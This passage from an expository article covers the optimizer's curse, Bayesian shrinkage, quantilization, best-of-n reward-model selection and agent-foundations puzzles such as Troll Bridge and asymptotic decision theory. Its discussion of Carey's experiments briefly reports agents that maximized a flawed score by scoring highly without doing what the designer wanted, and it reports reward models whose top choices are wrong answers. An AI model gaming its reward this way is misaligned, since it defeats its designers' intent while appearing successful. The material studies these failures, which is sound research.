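| 2³⁰⁰ | about 20.2s | 20.4s |

To prove the bound, let M be the largest of the n errors and t any positive number. By Jensen's inequality, e^(t × E[M]) is at most the average of e^(t × M). That average is at most the sum of the corresponding averages for the n separate errors, which is n × e^(t²s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + ts²/2. The right side is lowest when t = √(2 ln n)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln n). The proof doesn't use independence, so the bound also holds when the errors are related.

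The overestimate grows slowly because large normal errors are rare. The chance of an error above x falls roughly like e^(−x²/2s²), and the largest of n errors tends to be near the x where this chance is about 1/n, so x² grows in proportion to ln n. Doubling the bound requires raising the number of options to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. But the overestimate keeps growing, so an agent that keeps adding policies to its option set needs more accurate estimates as the set grows.

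The effect is smaller if one option clearly stands out. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with equally spaced true values and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the true values are equal, the expected disappointment is 0.85. With a gap of 1 between neighbouring values, it falls to 0.54, and the agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of 2, it falls to 0.21, and the agent picks the best option 92 per cent of the time.

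Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit.

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate may be making the best decision available and still be too optimistic about its value, as Andrew Gelman points out in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The overestimate can lead to a bad choice when the agent compares it with an option whose value it knows exactly. Suppose a thousand options are each worth 0, the errors in their estimates have standard deviation 1, and the agent could take a sure payment of 2 instead. Its highest estimate will be about 3.24, so it will usually turn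 down the 2 and get nothing.

### Shrinking estimates toward the prior

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before choosing. Suppose that before any analysis the agent expects the options' values to follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and that an estimate V has a normal error with variance s². If the options' values and errors are all independent, the expected value of an option given its estimate is

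m + v/(v + s²) × (V − m)

The adjustment moves the estimate toward the prior mean m, and moves it further when the error variance is larger. Suppose m is 0, the variances v and s² are both 1, and there are 1,000 options. The highest raw estimate averages 4.58. The adjustment halves it to 2.29, which is the average true value of the chosen option.

Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of the options if all the errors have the same variance, but it can if the variances differ. Suppose m is 0 and v is 1 again. Option A has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and option B has an estimate of 5 with an error variance of 9. The adjusted estimates are 2.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent should choose A. Without the adjustment, an agent comparing many options would tend to pick the ones it knew least about.

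Estimating each option by its expected value given the evidence removes this bias, even when the distributions are not normal. Let D be everything the agent has observed, let μᵢ be the true value of option i, and let Zᵢ = E[μᵢ given D] be the agent's estimate. The agent chooses an option k using only D, so D determines k. Therefore E[μₖ given D] = Zₖ, and averaging over all possible observations gives E[μₖ] = E[Zₖ]. On average, the chosen option is worth its estimate, regardless of how many options there are or how they are related.

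A reader of Gelman's post was puzzled because the curse seemed to contradict the rule about averages used in this proof. The rule applies to correct expectations given everything observed, whereas an unbiased estimate is correct on average for a fixed true value.

The proof also needs the prior to be right. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) simulated 10,000 experiments. Among those with statistically significant results, the shrunken estimates had no bias on average when the prior was correct, while the raw estimates were too high. In an earlier paper with the same title, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. If the agent with 1,000 options wrongly believed that v was 4, it would multiply its highest estimate by 0.8 instead of 0.5 and still be too optimistic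 by about 1.4.

The best correction also depends on what the agent wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between estimating the value of the truly best option, the value of the chosen option, and the regret from not having chosen the best. An agent deciding whether to take a sure payment needs the value of the chosen option, while one deciding whether to keep searching cares more about the regret.

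### Why calibration option by option is not enough

An agent can correct each estimate perfectly using that option's own evidence and still be badly wrong about the highest one. Suppose all the options have the same true value θ, drawn from a standard normal distribution. For each option i, the agent sees a signal Vᵢ = θ + eᵢ, where the errors eᵢ are independent with variance 1.

Given one signal alone, the expected value of θ is Vᵢ/2. These shrunken estimates are calibrated, so among all options with an estimate of 1, the average true value is 1. But the highest of 1,000 estimates averages 3.24/2, or 1.62, while the chosen option, like every other, is worth 0 on average. The highest estimate is therefore too high by an average of 1.62, or 2.43 with a million options.

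The agent wrongly ignores the other 999 signals. Given all of them, the expected value of θ is the sum of the signals divided by 1,001, which is almost exactly their average. Every option then has the same estimate, which is rarely off by more than 0.1.

Shared errors reduce the overestimate, whereas shared values increase it. If the same unknown error affects every estimate equally, it does not change the ranking, so picking the highest estimate doesn't select for it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about a score that always equals the true value plus a constant. If the shared part accounts for three quarters of the error variance and the options are equally good, the overestimate is half what it would be with independent errors.

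The joint correction is easy in this example because the agent knows all the options have the same value. In general, the agent has to work out how each option's value and error relate to those of every other option. If the values and errors are normally distributed, the usual method takes roughly n³ steps for n options, or about 10¹⁸ for a million options. With 2³⁰⁰ options, the agent couldn't even list the signals.

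Logical uncertainty makes this harder because the agent may not have worked out how the options are mathematically related. "Everything observed" may include the text of a program that computes each option's value. The correct expectation given that text is the exact value, so an agent that could apply the proof in full would not need estimates.

Kosoy's optimal estimators partly solve this problem, because their errors are almost uncorrelated with anything a polynomial-time program can compute from the question. If each question includes a short list of options, such a program can find the one with the highest estimate, so the estimate for the chosen option is still nearly correct on average. This guarantee doesn't cover an estimator that sees only one option at a time, or a search through 2³⁰⁰ options, which no polynomial-time program could carry out. Oesterheld and colleagues instead require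 that a rational agent not keep overestimating the options it chooses.

### Certain payoffs with uncertain estimates

The curse does not depend on chance in the world. Suppose the value of each of 1,000 options is the number of 1s in its own block of 100 binary digits of pi, which makes every value a mathematical fact. The agent has time to compute only 20 digits of each block, so it estimates each value by multiplying the number of 1s it finds by 5.

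If the digits behave like coin tosses, the best block typically has seventeen 1s among its first 20 digits, which gives an estimate of 85. The other 80 digits contain about forty 1s, as in any block, so the option's actual payoff is about 57. The estimate is too high by about 28, even though the payoff is not random.

An agent can reduce the error in a noisy measurement by repeating the measurement and taking the average, but repeating a calculation only gives the same seventeen 1s. To learn more, the agent has to compute digits it has not yet used. Twenty new digits from the winning block would contain ten 1s on average, and the agent would see that its estimate from the earlier digits was too high.

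### Thin and heavy tails

How much the agent gains by seeking ever higher estimates depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write an estimate as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. They ask what happens to the average V of the accepted options as the agent keeps raising the minimum U it will accept.

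Suppose first that the error X has thin tails, meaning that the chance of a large error falls faster than any exponential, as in a normal distribution. If the true value V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average V of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold for acceptance rises. For example, if V and X are independent and standard normal, an option with an estimate of 20 is worth 10 on average. The estimate is twice the expected value, but the agent still does better by choosing options with higher estimates.

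Heavy-tailed errors can remove this benefit entirely. Suppose V is still standard normal, but the chance of an error above x falls only like 1/x³. An error above 20 then has a chance of about 1 in 8,000, while a true value above 20 has a chance of about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹. An estimate of 20 therefore almost certainly results from a large error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the average value of the accepted options falls back to the average for a randomly chosen option as the threshold rises.

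The overestimate also grows much faster as the number of options increases. For one error distribution of this kind, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the highest of 1,000 errors averages about 14s and the highest of a million about 155s, compared with 3.24s and 4.86s for normal errors. A Bayesian agent that knew the errors were like this would distrust extreme estimates, and might prefer an option with an estimate of 3 to one with an estimate of 20.

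Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in reward models, which are programs trained to score the outputs of language models. They used one reward model to score 16,000 pieces of text generated by a language model. The scores were approximately normally distributed, which suggests thin-tailed errors. The reward model's scores for random text were harder to classify. The researchers' theorem about thin tails requires errors to be independent of true quality, and they caution that real errors probably are not.

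### Choosing at random from the top fraction

An agent that does not know what its errors are like can limit how strongly it selects for high estimates. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes quantilization, a method of this kind that MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor presented in 2016. The agent starts with a base distribution γ over options, such as how likely a person would be to choose each one. It ranks the options by estimated utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that part in proportion to γ.

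Suppose each option a also has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the estimates leave out. Restricting γ to a fraction q of its probability multiplies the probability of each remaining option by at most 1/q. If Q(a) is the probability that the agent picks a, then

expected cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under γ

For example, suppose γ gives equal probability to a million options, and the 100 with the highest estimates would be disastrous. An agent that takes the highest estimate will certainly cause a disaster. An agent with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top 10,000 options, so its chance of disaster is 1 per cent, which is 100 times the chance under γ.

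No method with the same guarantee for every possible cost gets a higher estimated utility than a quantilizer. If a method picked some option a with probability above γ(a)/q, a cost that fell only on that option would break the guarantee. The best method therefore starts with the highest-ranked option and gives each option probability γ(a)/q until the total reaches 1, as a quantilizer does.

Quantilization still tends to select options whose estimates are too high. If all the options are equally good and the errors are normal, the estimates in the top 1 per cent are too high by an average of 2.67 standard deviations of the error. That average stays about the same as the number of options grows, while the overestimate for the option with the highest estimate keeps rising.

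However, the agent cannot concentrate on a rare excellent option, even when it has correctly identified one. If γ gives every number the same probability and q = 0.01, an agent that has found the right number for the safe still enters it with a probability of only 100 × 2⁻³⁰⁰. The strength of the guarantee also depends on γ. If ordinary choices have a 1 per cent chance of disaster, a bound of 100 times that chance is 100 per cent, which gives no protection.

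Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. An agent that makes ten separate choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of choices up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under γ. That matters if the harm comes from the whole sequence rather than from any single choice.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilization's advantage depends on the direction of the errors. Quantilization gives the best guarantee if the hidden part of an option's value has an upper limit but could be very negative. If the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper one, either pure maximizing or copying γ gives a better guarantee.

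In Carey's experiments, quantilizers learned from human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. They did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximize a flawed score, which found ways to score highly without doing what the designer wanted. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation of the demonstrations on one task, controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of these was a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

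### Picking the best of many model outputs

Language models allow a direct test of choosing by estimate. In best-of-n sampling, a model generates n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. An answer can be returned only if it is among the n generated, so its chance of being returned is at most n times its chance of being generated in a single try. Best-of-n sampling therefore has the same bound on expected harm as quantilization with q = 1/n, and the bound weakens as n grows.

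Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested what happens as n rises from 1 to 512. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answered questions from GSM8K (mathematical word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (other kinds of reasoning). Each answer was either right or wrong, so Yu and colleagues could check whether the reward model's choices were correct. They also tried subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers, using a second network trained on typical answers to GSM8K questions.

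| Question set | Best accuracy, score only | Accuracy at n = 512, score only | Best accuracy, with penalty | Accuracy at n = 512, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on all three sets peaked and then fell as n increased. In one case, a long wrong answer ranked first out of 1,000 by score but 996th after the penalty. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, with 22.1 per cent accuracy at n = 512, and using the reward model's scores lowered accuracy when n was large.

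*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) offers an explanation for this decline based on the spread of the scores. If right answers have a higher average score but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, right answers tend to win in small samples, but in very large samples the highest score almost always belongs to a wrong answer. The optimizer's curse in its simplest form can't explain the decline. If the errors were independent and had the same normal distribution for every answer, the winning score would be inflated, but a larger sample would still tend to produce a better choice.

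For normally distributed scores, the change comes at roughly

n = exp(d² / 2g²)

where d is the difference between the average scores and g is the difference between the standard deviations. If right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.3, the formula gives about 260 answers.

Yano and colleagues examined 2,878 combinations of problems and models, with 10,000 answers for each. Right answers usually had a higher average score than wrong ones, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The researchers used the scores alone to estimate the sample size beyond which accuracy would fall, and stopped sampling there. Stopping early gave better results with fewer answers where large samples had been reducing accuracy, but brought no improvement where accuracy was still rising with sample size.

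## Judging options the agent never takes

An agent that chooses repeatedly can correct its estimate of an overrated option by taking the option and getting less than it expected. Its estimate of an underrated option is harder to correct, because it may never take that option and so never see that the estimate was wrong. If the agent is a program, it is also unclear what a correct estimate would be for an option it doesn't take. Its choice follows from its code, so supposing that it chose differently means supposing that a false mathematical statement is true, such as one that gives a wrong digit of pi.

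### Five or ten

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) describes an agent that takes either 5 or 10 each day and gets utility equal to a tenth of the number it takes. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility conditional on each choice, and takes the option with the higher estimate. It should learn to take the 10, but Garrabrant argues that with some logical inductors it takes the 5 forever.

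Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. It bets that the utility will be 0.5 if the agent takes the 5, and 0 if the agent takes the 10. These are conditional bets, which return the stake if the condition turns out false. No other trader can afford to move the prices much, so the agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate and it gets back its stake on the 10, so it has lost nothing and can do the same the next day.

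The inductor's prices for ordinary sentences can all be accurate while this happens. The conditional probability of A given B is P(A and B)/P(B). If the agent always takes the 5, the prices of "the agent takes the 10" and "the agent takes the 10 and gets utility 1" should both go to 0. When the first price is one in a million, the second can be anywhere between zero and one in a million without being noticeably wrong. The agent uses the second price divided by the first, which can then be anywhere from 0 to 1.

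This example is open to doubt, because the agent can easily prove from the definition of the utility that taking the 10 would give utility 1. Sam Eisenstat, commenting on Garrabrant's post, pointed out that an inductor handles the example correctly if it gives probability 1 to everything proved so far and keeps its other prices logically consistent. Cases are harder when the agent cannot prove what its options lead to and has to generalise from experience.

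The online essay *Passing Troll Bridge* argues that the construction fails even for the standard inductor. Once there is a proof that taking the 10 pays 10, a bet on that claim cannot lose in any plausible world, so the rule that caps losses no longer limits the size of the bet. A trader with little money can then outbid the wealthy one. But the essay also suggests that a suitable order of proofs could make any logical inductor settle on either option.

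### Exploration and its costs

The usual remedy is exploration, or sometimes taking an option that does not look best to learn what happens. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes the 10 whenever the price of "the agent takes the 10" is below a small threshold ε, and likewise for the 5. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher estimate. Traders cannot reliably predict when the agent will explore, because a confident prediction would change the price that triggers exploration.

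If the agent has been taking the 5, it now takes the 10 on about a fraction ε of days. The wealthy trader loses its bets about the 10 on those days, and eventually it has too little money to keep the estimate down. The agent then learns to take the 10 on all but at most a fraction ε of days. With ε = 0.01, its long-run average utility is at least 0.995.

Exploration can be disastrous if some options are very bad. Suppose one option is fatal and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of trying it each day. The agent's chance of surviving is about 37 per cent over a hundred days and about 0.004 per cent over a thousand. Exploring less and less often does not solve the problem. If the chance of trying the option on day n is 1/(n + 1), the agent is certain to try it eventually. If the chance is 1/(n + 1)², the agent has a 50 per cent chance of never trying it, but the same schedule may also make it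 miss an excellent option.

Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, prefers an agent that explores only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. Such an agent would not press a button it thought might destroy the world. If the button were actually harmless and useful, the agent might never find out.

The number of options is a second difficulty. An agent that spends 1 per cent of its days exploring 2³⁰⁰ options at random tries any particular one about once in 2 × 10⁹² days. A logical inductor can sometimes generalise from the options it has tried to similar ones, but this does not help with the safe.

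Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) considers an agent that keeps adding policies to its list so that the best one is eventually included. If the list grows too fast, most of its policies may have very inaccurate estimates on any given day, even though each policy's estimate eventually becomes accurate. The agent then tends to pick an overrated policy. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can correct this by betting against all the policies whose estimates are close to the highest. Demski thinks a suitable growth rate very likely exists but did not work it out.

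Exploration can also give misleading results when the agent's utility depends on how predictable it is. Garrabrant changes the utility in the example to

U = (A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000

where A is the number the agent takes and P(A = 5) is the inductor's price for "the agent takes the 5". At any given price p, taking the 10 gives 0.01 + 0.1p and taking the 5 gives 0.005 + 0.1p. The inductor cannot tell when the agent will explore, so p is the same whichever option the agent tries. The agent therefore learns that the 10 is better by 0.005 and almost always takes it. This drives p towards 0 and leaves the agent with a utility of about 0.01. If it reliably took the 5, p would be close to 1 and its utility would be about 0.105.

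This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's payoff depends on an earlier prediction of its choice. Many decision theorists would say the agent is right to take the 10 each day, because its choice cannot change a price already fixed. Garrabrant counts the result as a failure because the agent misses the much larger reward. He adds that the difficulty disappears if the predictor is powerful enough to foresee the exploration. Exploring by taking the 5 would then raise p, and the agent would learn to take the 5.

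### Proving what each option leads to

Another approach looks for proofs about the options and needs no exploration. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an algorithm for an agent that has its own source code and a complete description of its environment. The algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for an option such that Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent takes this option, this outcome results", and takes the first one it finds. In the original example, it starts with the outcome of getting 10, finds a proof that taking the 10 leads to that outcome, and takes the 10.

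In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. If the axioms prove that the agent does not take the 10, they also prove both "if the agent takes the 10, it gets nothing" and "if the agent takes the 10, it gets a million", so neither statement helps in judging the option.

The algorithm avoids this trap when it reasons about its own choice. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that the algorithm would not take some option. Peano arithmetic would then also prove that this option leads to the best outcome on the list, so the algorithm would take either this option or another one that provably leads to the best outcome. If the axioms are consistent, the algorithm cannot take the first option, so it takes the other and gets the best outcome.

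This protection does not work when the algorithm judges another program's options. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that can choose Low, Medium or High, worth 1, 2 and 3 respectively, but always chooses Low. Because the axioms prove that the program does not choose Medium, they also prove that choosing Medium would give 3. If the algorithm considers Medium before High, it wrongly identifies Medium as the best choice. The algorithm also needs a proof that an option leads to a particular outcome, so it cannot weigh risks.

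### Löb's theorem and the Troll Bridge

A less careful proof search can also mislead an agent about its own options. This can happen because, by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X is true" only when it also proves X.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X is true". Adding "not X" to its axioms gives a larger theory, which proves that Peano arithmetic does not prove X. If Peano arithmetic does not prove X, adding "not X" causes no contradiction, so the larger theory also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the larger theory must be inconsistent. "Not X" therefore contradicts the original axioms, so they prove X.

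Suppose an agent choosing between 5 and 10 first looks for a proof of the sentence "taking the 5 gives 5, and taking the 10 gives 0", and takes the 5 if it finds one. If the sentence is provable, the agent takes the 5 and gets 5. The part about the 10 is then true only because the agent does not take it. The axioms therefore prove that the sentence is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem the sentence is provable, so the agent takes the 5.

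A common defence is the "chicken rule", which makes the agent immediately take any option that it proves it will not take. As long as the agent's axioms are consistent, no such proof exists. Exploration is the probabilistic version, in which the agent takes any option that it seems almost certain not to take.

In the Troll Bridge problem, mainly due to Eisenstat, this defence harms the agent. An agent can stay where it is, which is worth 5, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely. If the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent would do well to cross every day except when exploring, but in a 2017 post Demski sketches an argument that an agent using a logical inductor will eventually refuse to cross. Let X be "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up".

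1. Suppose there is a proof of X.
2. The inductor takes account of the proof, so the agent expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying. It therefore stays unless it is exploring.
3. If the agent crosses, it must be exploring.
4. The troll blows up the bridge when the agent explores by crossing, so X is true.
5. The axioms can reproduce this reasoning, so they prove "if X is provable, then X is true".
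6. By Löb's theorem, they prove X.
7. The agent finds the proof of X and stops crossing except when it explores.

The agent may have crossed safely a thousand times before it finds this proof. Afterwards it crosses only to explore, so the bridge blows up every time and its experience confirms the belief. The argument works however small the risk is, even if the agent explores on only one day in a million or an explosion is only slightly worse than staying.

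An agent that learns only from rewards can also fail to cross if it starts out pessimistic, because it then tries the bridge only when exploring and always sees an explosion. If it starts out optimistic, it keeps crossing. Demski considers Troll Bridge more serious because the logical agent stops crossing whatever it believed at first.

An agent built like this does cross only when it is exploring, and one could argue that this makes the agent right. But it behaves this way only because it acts on the proof. If it disregarded the proof, it could cross safely.

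Another doubt is whether the argument is valid for agents with limited time. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but on a given day the agent knows only the proofs it has found. Critch (2016) partly answers this doubt in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* by proving a version of the theorem for agents with limited resources for writing and checking proofs.

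Step 2 is less certain, because it assumes the inductor responds strongly enough to a proof. In a comment on Demski's post, Paul Christiano asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the initial wealth traded to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 1 as soon as a statement is proved, a proof of X would ruin this trader immediately. He was less sure about a standard inductor, whose prices move towards 1 quickly but not immediately.

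According to *Passing Troll Bridge*, the standard inductor can probably also fail, because it allows unlimited bets on proved statements. The essay proposes limiting how many shares a trader can buy or sell, even after a proof, and adding a wealthy trader that keeps the estimate for crossing just above the value of staying. To lower the estimate, other traders would have to sell shares that pay 1 whenever the agent crosses safely, for about 0.51 each. They would lose money on average, so they probably could not outlast the wealthy trader. A proof of X would then no longer be enough to make the agent stay, and step 2 would fail.

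The essay calls this solution "horribly hacky". The claim about which trader runs out of money first is only a conjecture. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, although the essay argues that it keeps all the properties proved in the original paper. The solution works only because the designer knows in advance that the agent should cross.

### Beliefs about what would have happened

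Demski's 2021 essay looks for constraints on an agent's beliefs about what would happen if it took each option. It rejects the search for one correct way to work out what an untaken option would have led to. Probability theory constrains beliefs in a similar way, since it requires the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1 but does not determine the right probability of rain. The weakest of Demski's constraints is that if the agent believes A would happen if it did B, and it does B, then A must happen. The agent can test such a belief by doing B.

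Demski thinks this constraint is too weak. He argues that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from any agent whose estimate of what an option would lead to differs from its expectation conditional on taking that option. He concludes that the two should agree in real situations. But he does not want to calculate one from the other, because he thinks they should be able to differ in some hypothetical situations.

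This freedom would solve Troll Bridge. Suppose there is a proof of X. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to 0, but its estimate of what would happen if it crossed can stay at 10. It may then cross because crossing looks good, in which case the bridge stays up. The axioms therefore no longer prove that X is true if it is provable, so Löb's theorem does not apply and no proof of X appears. Nothing then lowers the conditional expectation, so the two numbers never differ.

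Demski has not found a learning rule that would make the two agree. He considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which an open box contains 1, and a closed box contains 10 if a perfect predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. Taking only the closed box therefore gives 10, and taking both gives 1. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to do either, and wrongly believes that the contents do not depend on its choice. It then values taking only the closed box at 5 and taking both at 6.

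The agent now takes only the closed box and gets 10. A trader that knew the correct values could have bought a share in the closed box at 5 and made a profit of 5. But the agent now thinks that taking both boxes would have given 11. If the trader had also sold a share in both boxes at 6, it would lose 5 at the new price, which cancels the profit. Nothing ever settles what taking both boxes would have given that day, so the mistaken belief can survive.

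Conditional bets would cancel the trade on both boxes and let the trader keep its profit. But the conditional bets that traders can build from ordinary shares respond to proofs in the way that causes trouble at the bridge. Demski suggests a new kind that does not, but this would mean giving up the usual formula for conditional probability, P(A and B)/P(B), and he has not worked out how such bets would function.

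### Models that accept any choice

Asymptotic decision theory replaces direct estimates for the options with a list of candidate models of how choices lead to outcomes. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* explains, each model is a program that takes a way of choosing as its input and outputs a utility. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate these outputs, and proceeds in two steps:

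1. It puts its own decision procedure into each model and compares the expected output with the utility it expects in reality. It rejects the model if they differ by more than a margin that shrinks to 0 over time.
2. For each remaining model, it estimates how much it would get by choosing the best option according to that model. It follows the model with the highest such value.

Suppose the agent has been taking 5 when it could have taken 10. A pessimistic model in which the 10 gives nothing passes the test, because it correctly predicts the 5. The correct model also passes. The best result is 5 in the pessimistic model and 10 in the correct one, so the agent follows the correct model and takes the 10. A third model in which either choice gives 20 fails the test whatever the agent does.

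A model's output for an untaken option comes from an ordinary computation, which can be run later to settle bets on that output. The agent therefore does not need to explore in this case, and a wealthy trader cannot permanently distort the estimates of the output.

The theory can also handle some cases in which the payoff depends on predictions of the agent's action. Suppose action 2 pays $1,000, and the agent also receives $1,000,000 times the inductor's probability that the agent takes action 1. An exploring agent learns to take action 2 and ends up with about $1,000. In the correct model, changing the agent's way of choosing also changes the prediction. Always taking action 1 therefore gives $1,000,000, and an agent that learns to use this model takes action 1.

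The optimism that makes exploration unnecessary causes a failure when there are infinitely many models. Suppose the agent can press a button or leave it alone. Leaving it alone is worth 0.5. Pressing it always gives an electric shock, which is worth 0. Model k predicts that the first k presses give a shock and that every later press is worth 1. After a thousand shocks, the agent has rejected models 0 to 999, but model 1,000 predicts that the next press will be worth 1. The same problem arises after any number of shocks, so the agent presses the button forever.

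One could subtract a penalty from the value of more complicated models. If the penalty for model k eventually exceeded 0.5, the agent would stop pressing. But it would also stop too soon if the button did start giving rewards after very many shocks.

Even with finitely many models, an agent that picks the best strategy according to a model can do worse in that model than a single strategy on its list. An earlier paper on the theory claimed to prove otherwise, but its proof assumed that a random mixture of two equally good strategies is just as good as either one. Suppose a player and its opponent independently choose A or B using the same probabilities, and the player gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Always choosing A gives 1, and so does always choosing B. An agent that treats these strategies as equally good and picks each half the time matches its opponent only half the time,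 so it averages ½.

In another counterexample, a predictor always puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes this particular agent will not take. The agent never gets the money, but always taking the left box or always taking the right box would each have earned about $500 a round, because the agent switches between the boxes unpredictably. The problem is arguably unfair, since the predictor targets a particular agent, but nobody has found a fully satisfactory definition of a fair problem.

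*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) partly repairs the theory by adding a second test. For each model, the test compares the value of putting the chosen option into the model with the value of putting in the agent itself, given that the agent chose to follow that model. The test then multiplies the difference by the probability that the agent follows the model. If the agent almost never follows the model, the conditional estimate may be unreliable, but multiplying by a probability near 0 makes the error harmless.

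If the agent uses this test and some further conditions hold, its average shortfall compared with always using the correct model goes to 0. The conditions include that the correct model is on a finite list and passes both tests. The proof does not extend to a growing list, mainly because the tests may have to become strict so quickly that even the correct model fails them.

### Agents that predict one another

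An agent's model of the world may have to include other agents that are predicting that agent. This can lead to contradictions. If a program asks a perfect predictor whether it will output 1, and then does the opposite of what the predictor says, neither "yes" nor "no" can be correct.

Reflective oracles avoid the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program cannot settle itself. As Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a reflective oracle answers whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the same oracle. It must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random if the probability equals p. If the contrary program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, the oracle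 answers "yes" half the time. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the random answer is allowed.

Kusum studies a predictor that uses such an oracle to combine all the hypotheses that programs with access to the oracle can express, giving more weight to simpler ones. The predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of its data. For example, it can learn that every second bit repeats the one before, even if the other bits follow no computable pattern. The standard form of Solomonoff's theory can fail to learn this.

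Kusum also bounds the number of mistakes. If the description of the rule and a fixed constant add up to 100 bits, the expected number of times the predictor violates the rule by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. Logical induction has no comparable bound. But Kusum's bound applies only to predictions about the sequence the predictor observes, not to predictions about what would have followed an action the agent did not take.

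*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles in a theory of choice. Its agents predict both their observations and their own actions, and choose the action that would lead them to expect the best outcome if they learned they would take it. Suppose two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. An agent that holds the other's choice fixed always does better by not cooperating. The paper's agents can recognise that they are alike, so each expects the other to make the same choice, and both cooperate.

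A reflective oracle lets each agent consider hypotheses about a world that contains agents like itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's behaviour is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no agent takes. An agent that always takes the 5 because it believes the 10 would give nothing is choosing correctly given its beliefs, and it never observes anything that contradicts them.

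### Computing power does not settle the question

Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm requires a halting oracle, which determines whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this, so they present the algorithm as a definition of good choice rather than a practical method. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly either, but according to Kusum, a suitable one is computable in the limit, as some coherent probabilities are.

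Agents that use logical inductors, including those that explore and those that follow asymptotic decision theory, need a finite but impractical amount of computation for each choice. Demski's proposal has no algorithm yet, so its computing needs are unknown.

Unlimited computing power is enough to determine any digit of pi, but not the value of an option the agent never takes. A halting oracle can confirm that "if the agent takes the 10, it gets nothing" is provable, but the statement may be provable only because the agent takes the 5 instead. One response is to stop estimating the value of untaken options and judge an agent only by the results of the choices it makes.

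## Learning to choose by testing recommendations

In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, the reward of an option that the agent does not take is undefined. The agent faces a sequence of rounds, and in each one it sees a finite set of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The next round may offer quite different options. The agent aims only for a high reward in the current round, so it should take a box containing a reward of 1 even if this lowers its rewards for the next thousand rounds.

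### Promises and tests

A hypothesis is a program that recommends one option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. In a chess game, a hypothesis might recommend a knight move and promise 0.6. The agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. The theorist decides which hypotheses to include, such as all programs that run within some time limit. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, must meet two conditions.

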